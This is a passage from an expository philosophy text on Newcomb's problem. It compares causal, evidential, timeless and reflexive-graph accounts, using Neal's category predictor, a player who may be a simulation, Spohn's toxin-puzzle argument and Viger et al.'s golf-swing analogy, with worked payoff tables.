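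| | Probability of a full box given one-boxing, given two-boxing | Probability that it would be full if she took one box, if she took both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent free choice | q, q | q, q |
| Contingent free choice, predictor right in every world | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Causal theorist | 0.9, 0.1 | q, q |

In the first two rows, the two kinds of probability are equal, so the same act maximizes both evidential and causal expected utility. A player has to decide which kind of probability to use only in the last row.

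## When the predictor runs a copy of the choice

Giacopelli's player makes the same choice at two entangled events, one that the oracle visits and one that comes after the filler has acted. Two events can also match without a trip to the future. The predictor may have run the player's decision procedure in advance, so that the same procedure runs twice, or something earlier, such as the player's character, may have shaped both the forecast and the choice. In either case, everything the forecast depends on happens before the filler acts, so the graph of the game has no cycle.

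People who accept one of these readings still disagree about which boxes to take. They differ over whether the player can treat the earlier event as part of what she is now deciding.

### Predictors that could exist

Neal thinks the debate has lasted so long because people leave the predictor mysterious. He describes one that somebody with enough money and few scruples could build today. It sorts people into categories by ordinary facts, such as whether they were born in North America, have taken a philosophy course, are under 180 centimetres tall and have a brain larger than 1,300 cubic centimetres. These four yes-or-no facts give 16 categories. Twenty would give more than a million, so the predictor would need a statistical model instead of a count.

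The predictor also has to know how many people in each category take one box. Asking them isn't reliable, because people may act differently when the money is real. So the predictor stages fake games. It tells a sample of people that its forecasts are, say, 70 per cent accurate, bribes others to pose as satisfied former players, and watches what the sample does. Then it works out how accurate it could be with these data. If the answer isn't 70 per cent, it tries again with new people and a different figure until it can achieve the accuracy it announces, and then it can run honest games.

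With the two groups described earlier, the predictor could reach an accuracy of 77 per cent. In another of Neal's examples, three groups make up 20, 30 and 50 per cent of the population, and 80, 10 and 70 per cent of their members take one box. The highest accuracy the predictor can achieve for one-boxers and two-boxers alike is 70.7 per cent. It does this by forecasting one box for everyone in the first group, both boxes for everyone in the second, and one box for a random 63.3 per cent of the third. With Giacopelli's prizes, one-boxing has an evidential expected utility of 707,000 and two-boxing 303,000.

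These figures apply to a player who doesn't know her category. If she knows it but has no idea how people in it choose, her own choice is evidence about them. Taking one box suggests that they tend to take one box, and so that the predictor expected her to. Neal works this out for two categories and a predictor that is 70 per cent accurate, assuming that the player starts with no view about how common one-boxing is in either category. If the categories are the same size, she should give the forecast exactly a 70 per cent chance of being right. If they contain 80 and 20 per cent of the population, she should give it a 71.7 per cent chance if she is in the larger category and 63.1 per cent if she is in the smaller.

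Her knowledge of herself is a bigger threat. Someone who thinks of an unusual argument for two-boxing may doubt that a predictor who knows only her height and schooling anticipated it. The predictor can reduce such doubts by keeping its categories secret. Neal needs only a case that we can easily imagine, and he doesn't promise that secrecy would always work. In such a case, an evidentialist and a causal theorist would disagree about a game that involves no alien or oracle.

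### One forecast for a whole city

Neal next considers a case without individual forecasts. Suppose the players are adults in Toronto, and they have good evidence that either 80 per cent of Torontonians take one box or 80 per cent take both. The predictor knows which is true, and puts the million in everyone's opaque box if most people take one box and in nobody's if most take both.

A player who finds the two possibilities equally likely, and considers herself typical, learns something from her own choice:

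P(full | one-boxing) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Similarly, P(full | two-boxing) is 0.2. The evidential expected utilities are 800,000 for one-boxing and 210,000 for two-boxing. Yet all the players' boxes have the same contents, so every two-boxer in the city leaves with 10,000 more than every one-boxer. Neal concludes that nobody in this game can taunt two-boxers for being poorer.

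An evidentialist can bring the taunt back by looking at more than one city. Take two cities with 1,000 players each, one with 800 one-boxers and the other with 200:

| | Mostly one-boxers | Mostly two-boxers | Average over both cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 1,000,000 | 0 | 800,000 |
| Two-boxers | 1,010,000 | 10,000 | 210,000 |

Two-boxers do better than one-boxers within each city but far worse overall, because most of them live where the boxes are empty. Neal accepts that this can happen. He describes the same pattern for groups of people in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and answers that nobody controls which group they belong to. This seems the right answer for someone who has lived in Toronto all her life and is deciding whether to give up 10,000 euros.

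### From the smoker to the boxes

The city is one step in Neal's case for taking both boxes. He starts with the smoking lesion, where even most evidentialists would smoke. The tickle defence explains this by the smoker's awareness of her urge, so Neal changes the story to one where everyone wants to smoke and knows the facts. The lesion now makes people more likely to reason their way to smoking, so they can't tell from an urge beforehand whether they have it.

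Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential theory, thinks such a lesion is absurd because it would also have to produce smoking among people who have never heard of the link with cancer. Neal replies that we can imagine a population in which everyone has heard of the link. Neal would still smoke, and he sees no relevant difference between this case, the city and the standard game with a predictor that uses categories. He asks one-boxers where in this series of cases they start to disagree.

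They may well disagree about the second lesion, where the tickle defence stops working. Neal also argues that a realistic forecast has too many causes to picture. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where the predictor might rely on church membership, library loans or bowling scores. He thinks a player who knew exactly how these were connected to her choice would take both boxes. Since this holds for every possible set of connections, she should also take both when she doesn't know them.

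That last step is dominance reasoning again, with causal connections as the states. Ahmed rejects it in a similar case, arguing that the chooser's decision is evidence about the box before she learns such details but not afterwards, so she faces two different problems. The example still challenges one-boxers, because it is hard to believe that leaving 10,000 euros behind is a way of getting a million from someone who looked up a bowling score.

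### A player who may be the simulation

Neal doubts that a predictor could ever reach an accuracy like 99.99 per cent by sorting people into categories, because a stray memory or a broken pencil can change the course of someone's thinking. To foresee such changes, he argues, the predictor would have to measure the chooser's brain in detail and simulate her thoughts and the room she is sitting in before filling the box.

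He assumes functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. On this view, the simulated player is conscious and her thoughts are just like the real player's, so a player who is deliberating can't tell which one she is. Her choice determines which boxes she takes if she is real, and whether the predictor fills the opaque box for the real player if she is the simulation.

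Suppose she wants the real player to have as much money as possible, whichever of them she is. With Giacopelli's prizes, the real player receives:

| | She is real, simulation takes one | She is real, simulation takes both | She is simulated, real player takes one | She is simulated, real player takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,010,000 |
| She takes both | 1,010,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
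| Gain from one-boxing | −10,000 | −10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Neither choice dominates. Two-boxing is better in the first two columns and one-boxing in the last two. A causal theorist therefore needs probabilities, but only for being real or simulated, since the gain doesn't depend on what the other one does. If the two are equally likely,

U(one-boxing) − U(two-boxing) = 0.5 × (−10,000) + 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 495,000.

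With the usual 1,000 dollars in the visible box, Neal calculates a figure of 499,500. This calculation doesn't use the accuracy of the forecast, but in the evidential one, one-boxing leads by 990,000 times the accuracy because the player also treats her choice as favorable evidence about what the other version of her does.

Causal theory, without any change, recommends one-boxing here because a simulated player's choice comes before the predictor fills the box and affects what goes in it. Even a small chance of being simulated is enough. If that chance is t, one-boxing is better when 1,000,000 t exceeds 10,000 (1 − t), or when t is above about 0.0099.

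The argument needs the simulated player to care about the real one, because the simulated player will get no money herself and the predictor will probably switch her off soon after she decides. A player who wouldn't care about the real player's winnings if she were simulated should choose as though she were real, and causal theory then recommends taking both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone who can never rule out being the real player. If she is equally likely to be real or simulated, she only has to value a euro for the real player at more than a hundredth of a euro for herself for the argument to work.

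Readers who don't think a simulation would be conscious can also reject the argument. A player who knows she is conscious then knows she is real, and Neal thinks she should take both boxes. The simulation may also be impossible, since quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a physical state. Neal thinks a good but imperfect copy may be possible in principle, though it would sometimes choose differently from the original.

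Someone might object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, because the player isn't sure that the box has already been filled or left empty. Neal allows for that objection but draws the same lesson whether or not it holds. One-boxing is most attractive when the predictor is almost perfect. If only a simulation could be that good, the attraction is no evidence against causal theory, because causal theory also recommends one-boxing in that case.

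This is also a natural way to read Giacopelli's graph without time travel. The simulated choice is event 3 and the real one is event 6. The two don't have to match, however, and sometimes it pays if they don't. Neal considers a predictor that runs three simulations and goes by the majority. If the real player and each simulation independently take one box with probability p, the expected winnings are

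1,000,000 × [p³ + 3p²(1 − p)] + 10,000 × (1 − p).

With Giacopelli's prizes, the expected payoff is highest when p is about 0.9983, where it is about 8 euros more than the million from always taking one box. If only one of the three simulated players takes both boxes, the prediction is still one box, but a real player who takes both gets an extra 10,000 euros. This small gain would be impossible if the real and simulated players had to make the same choice. Neal takes this as a reason to treat them as separate people making separate choices.

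### One computation behind both events

Timeless decision theory treats the agent's choice and the copy's choice as one choice. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) starts from Bayes nets with causal arrows and adds uncertainty about the results of computations. Someone who sees two identical calculators start on the same long sum doesn't know what number they will show, but does know that both will show the same one. A graph of physical causes may miss this connection, because neither calculator affects the other. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the result of the sum, with an arrow to each display.

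In Newcomb's problem, the node stands for the output of the player's decision procedure. One arrow goes from it to her act, and another to the forecast, because the predictor has worked out what the same procedure will do:

```
output of the procedure --+--> act ---------------------+
                          |                             +--> payoff
                          +--> forecast --> opaque box -+
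```

To evaluate a choice, she supposes that the output takes that value and follows both arrows. The forecast is right with probability p2 if the output is "one box" and p1 if it is "both boxes", so Giacopelli's formula gives the expected payoffs. With both rates at 0.9, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff by 790,000, so she takes one box.

These are also the evidential values, but the two theories differ when the link is a gene. In Yudkowsky's version of the smoking lesion, a gene causes deadly throat abscesses and a tendency to chew gum, while the gum itself protects against them:

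| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Doesn't have the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

Suppose that 90 per cent of chewers have the gene, but only 10 per cent of other people do. The death rate is then 80.9 per cent among chewers and 19.8 per cent among the rest, so an evidentialist without a tickle defence avoids gum. An agent who uses the timeless graph chews. No arrow on that graph runs from the output of her decision procedure to her genes, so supposing that the output is "chew" doesn't change the probability that she has the gene, and it lowers her risk of death by 10 percentage points if she has it and 3 if she doesn't.

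Nozick had asked one-boxers what makes Newcomb's problem different from cases like this. Yudkowsky offers a test. Suppose people could make unbreakable resolutions. Before the predictor examined her, even a causal theorist would resolve to take one box, because the resolution would cause the predictor to put in the million. She would have no reason to resolve never to chew gum, since that wouldn't remove the gene. This is a real difference, but it concerns what she should do before the examination. A two-boxer can agree about that and still take both boxes if she has made no such resolution.

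The main objection to the timeless calculation is that the player doesn't control the forecast. Someone who multiplies 7 by 8 today is sure to get the same answer as someone who did it yesterday, but today's calculation had no influence on yesterday's. Likewise, the predictor has already run the procedure, and the player's deliberation is a second run. She may learn from her choice what the first run produced, but counting the million as a result of that choice credits her with power over something that has already happened.

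A defender can reply that she isn't trying to change the past. She doesn't yet know what her procedure will output, and the same reasoning settles it for her as settled it for the predictor, so it makes no sense for her to plan on one output in her own run and a different one in the predictor's. This is a good reply if the runs are identical, but it shows only that they agree, which a two-boxer can accept. She still has to decide whether to hold the earlier run fixed when she imagines choosing differently. Neal points out that the alternatives imagined in functional decision theory, a later theory of this kind by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, can differ in the past, while those in causal theory differ only in the future. Dupuy's projected time also allows alternatives that differ in the past.

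The timeless graph also requires a predictor that works out the player's procedure. Neal's category predictor doesn't do this, because it knows only how other people have chosen. If functional theory therefore recommends taking both boxes against this predictor, its followers will end up as poor as causal theorists in that game and lose one of their favourite arguments. If it recommends taking one box, a player has to imagine that if her output had been different, strangers' past choices would have been different too, which Neal calls "a rather extravagant hypothetical".

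Suppose the predictor runs the player's procedure correctly with probability k, and otherwise bases its prediction on her category, which her output doesn't affect. Changing the output from "both boxes" to "one box" then raises the probability of a full box by k. One-boxing is better when k is above 0.01, the same threshold that Sjölander found for a predictor that responds to the theory people follow.

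Neal suspects that such theories add little. If the model is crude, he takes both boxes, and if it is good enough to be conscious, causal theory already recommends taking one. But many models may fall between these two cases. For example, someone who knows that a friend always reasons like Lewis can forecast that she will take both boxes without reproducing her experience of deciding.

### A decision that causes the forecast

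A causal theorist can also put the choice before the forecast by separating the decision from the act of taking the boxes. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had been an ardent two-boxer since 1976, but he came to think that complaining that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality was a sign of poor rationality. His *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) argues for one-boxing within causal theory.

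He uses decision graphs, which look a little like decision trees but work differently. The lines of a tree show the order of events in time, not what causes what. In a decision graph, a node is a variable with several possible values, and an arrow means that one variable directly influences another. The decision graph for Newcomb's problem has only three nodes:

```
act --> payoff <-- forecast
```

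Going through the values of the variables in this graph gives the tree of four histories. No arrow points to the act, because the player treats it as hers to settle, not to predict. Since the act doesn't cause the forecast either, the two are probabilistically independent. The predictor's record therefore doesn't affect her choice, and she takes both boxes.

Spohn then adds the decision itself as a node. By this he means the whole combination of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. He calls the result a reflexive graph, because the player now includes her own deciding in her picture of the situation. A decision can have effects besides the act, as when someone's face gives away what she is about to do. If the predictor picks up on the decision, the graph is:

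```
decision --+--> act -------+
           |               +--> payoff
           +--> forecast --+
```

All these arrows are causal and run forward in time. Deciding to take one box makes the million likely to be in the opaque box, so causal decision theory recommends one-boxing if the forecast is accurate enough.

Spohn thinks another puzzle makes this easier to accept. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a scientist offers $10,000 to anyone who, by midnight, intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of sickness. A brain scanner checks the intention, and the person keeps the money whether or not she drinks. If she leaves the real decision until noon, she will have no reason to drink, and because she can foresee this, she can't form the intention. Spohn answers that the scientist asked her to decide before midnight, and that deciding, in his sense, includes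 refusing to reconsider. She decides to drink because $10,000 is worth an afternoon of sickness, and at noon she drinks without further thought.

Spohn needs a special rule to remove the decision node from the graph while still representing the same situation. Normally, when we remove a common cause, we draw an arrow from its earlier effect to its later one, which here would run from the forecast to the act. But decision graphs delete all arrows into acts, so the forecast and the act would no longer be linked, and two-boxing would win again. Spohn instead draws the arrow from the act to the forecast. He insists that this arrow reflects a common cause that the smaller graph leaves out, not backwards causation. He argues that a side effect of the decision should be treated the same way whether it comes before or after the act, and an arrow from the act to a later side effect would be kept.

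A two-boxer could treat them alike by deleting both arrows. If the decision has already had its side effects, the act doesn't produce them, whatever the order. The special rule therefore can't persuade anyone who thinks the player should evaluate her act. The larger graph, in which she evaluates her decision, could persuade them if she hasn't yet made that decision.

In Newcomb's problem, the player seems to decide too late, since she starts to deliberate when the box is already full or empty. Spohn proposes that a rational player was committed to one box all along and only discovers this by deliberating. He compares her commitment to beliefs people hold without having considered them, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. The comparison is reasonable for somebody with settled habits of thought. But if the player is only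 discovering a commitment, it is unclear what she has left to decide, and advice about the best decision comes too late to help her.

### A choice as a follow-through

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher’s paradox*, try to fill this gap by treating a decision as a process that takes place over time. (The game-show story that Neal criticised, in which a graduate student leaves with the smaller sum, is theirs.) They say that a choice is rational only if it fits with the person's other beliefs, desires and ways of reasoning. These shape both the choice and what the predictor sees in the interview, so the choice and the contents of the box aren't independent, and the argument from dominance fails.

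Viger and colleagues compare the game to a golf swing. The ball has left before the follow-through begins, so the follow-through can't affect its flight. Yet golfers who don't follow through hit bad shots, because the whole swing is one movement. An injured golfer might reason that she should always stop after hitting the ball, because if she has hit it well, stopping will protect her shoulder without spoiling the shot, and if she has hit it badly, following through won't help. They say a golfer who reasons this way will keep hitting bad shots.

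The comparison works for a golfer who plans to stop her swing, since the plan spoils the first part of it, but not for one who swings normally and stops because somebody shouts after the ball has gone. Stopping then doesn't affect her shot, and it is easier on her shoulder. A player who sincerely intended during the interview to take one box, and thinks of the argument for two only afterwards, seems more like the second golfer.

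This is close to Neal's reply to both accounts. He thinks it is common sense that people can reconsider and reach a different conclusion, and his version of the problem gives the player plenty of time to do so after the predictor has finished. Spohn has to say that someone who expects to decide again hasn't decided yet. Viger and colleagues have a better answer, because they allow the player to change her mind several times. Their predictor foresees her final choice, even if she changes her mind late. If it does, the player who reconsiders will probably find the box empty, and Neal's reply doesn't make the forecast any less reliable.

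But a common cause isn't enough to justify one-boxing. The smoking gene is also a common cause, and few people would give up harmless cigarettes because of it. Viger and colleagues therefore need a claim about what would have happened if a one-boxer had chosen differently. They deny that a one-boxer with a million would have had more if she had taken both boxes. They say she would have taken both only if she had been a different sort of person at the interview, and the predictor would have noticed. A causal theorist grants that taking both would be out of character for her, but still imagines the same woman, with the same past and the same full box, taking the second one too.

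### What changes with the choice

With a predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time, the accounts compare as follows:

| Account | What varies with the choice | What stays fixed | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal theory, predictor uses categories | The act | The player's category, other people's choices, the forecast | Both |
| Causal theory, player may be simulated | The act if she is real, the forecast if she is simulated | What the other one does | One |
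| Timeless theory | The procedure's output, and with it the act and the forecast | Her genes, and anything else that doesn't depend on the output | One |
| Spohn's reflexive graph | The decision, and with it the act and the forecast | Whatever came before the decision | One |
| Decision as an extended process | The act, the character that would have led to it, and the forecast | The predictor's way of reading character | One |

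Suppose a player first hears of the game after the box has been filled, and the predictor forecast her choice using a detailed but unconscious model of how she reasons. On the timeless account, she should take one box because the model ran her decision procedure. Viger and colleagues agree, but because the model captured her character. Spohn can agree only if the player was already committed to taking one box before she learned the rules. On Neal's view, she should take both boxes. Because the model was not conscious, she can be sure that she is the real player and that nothing she does now will affect what is in the box.
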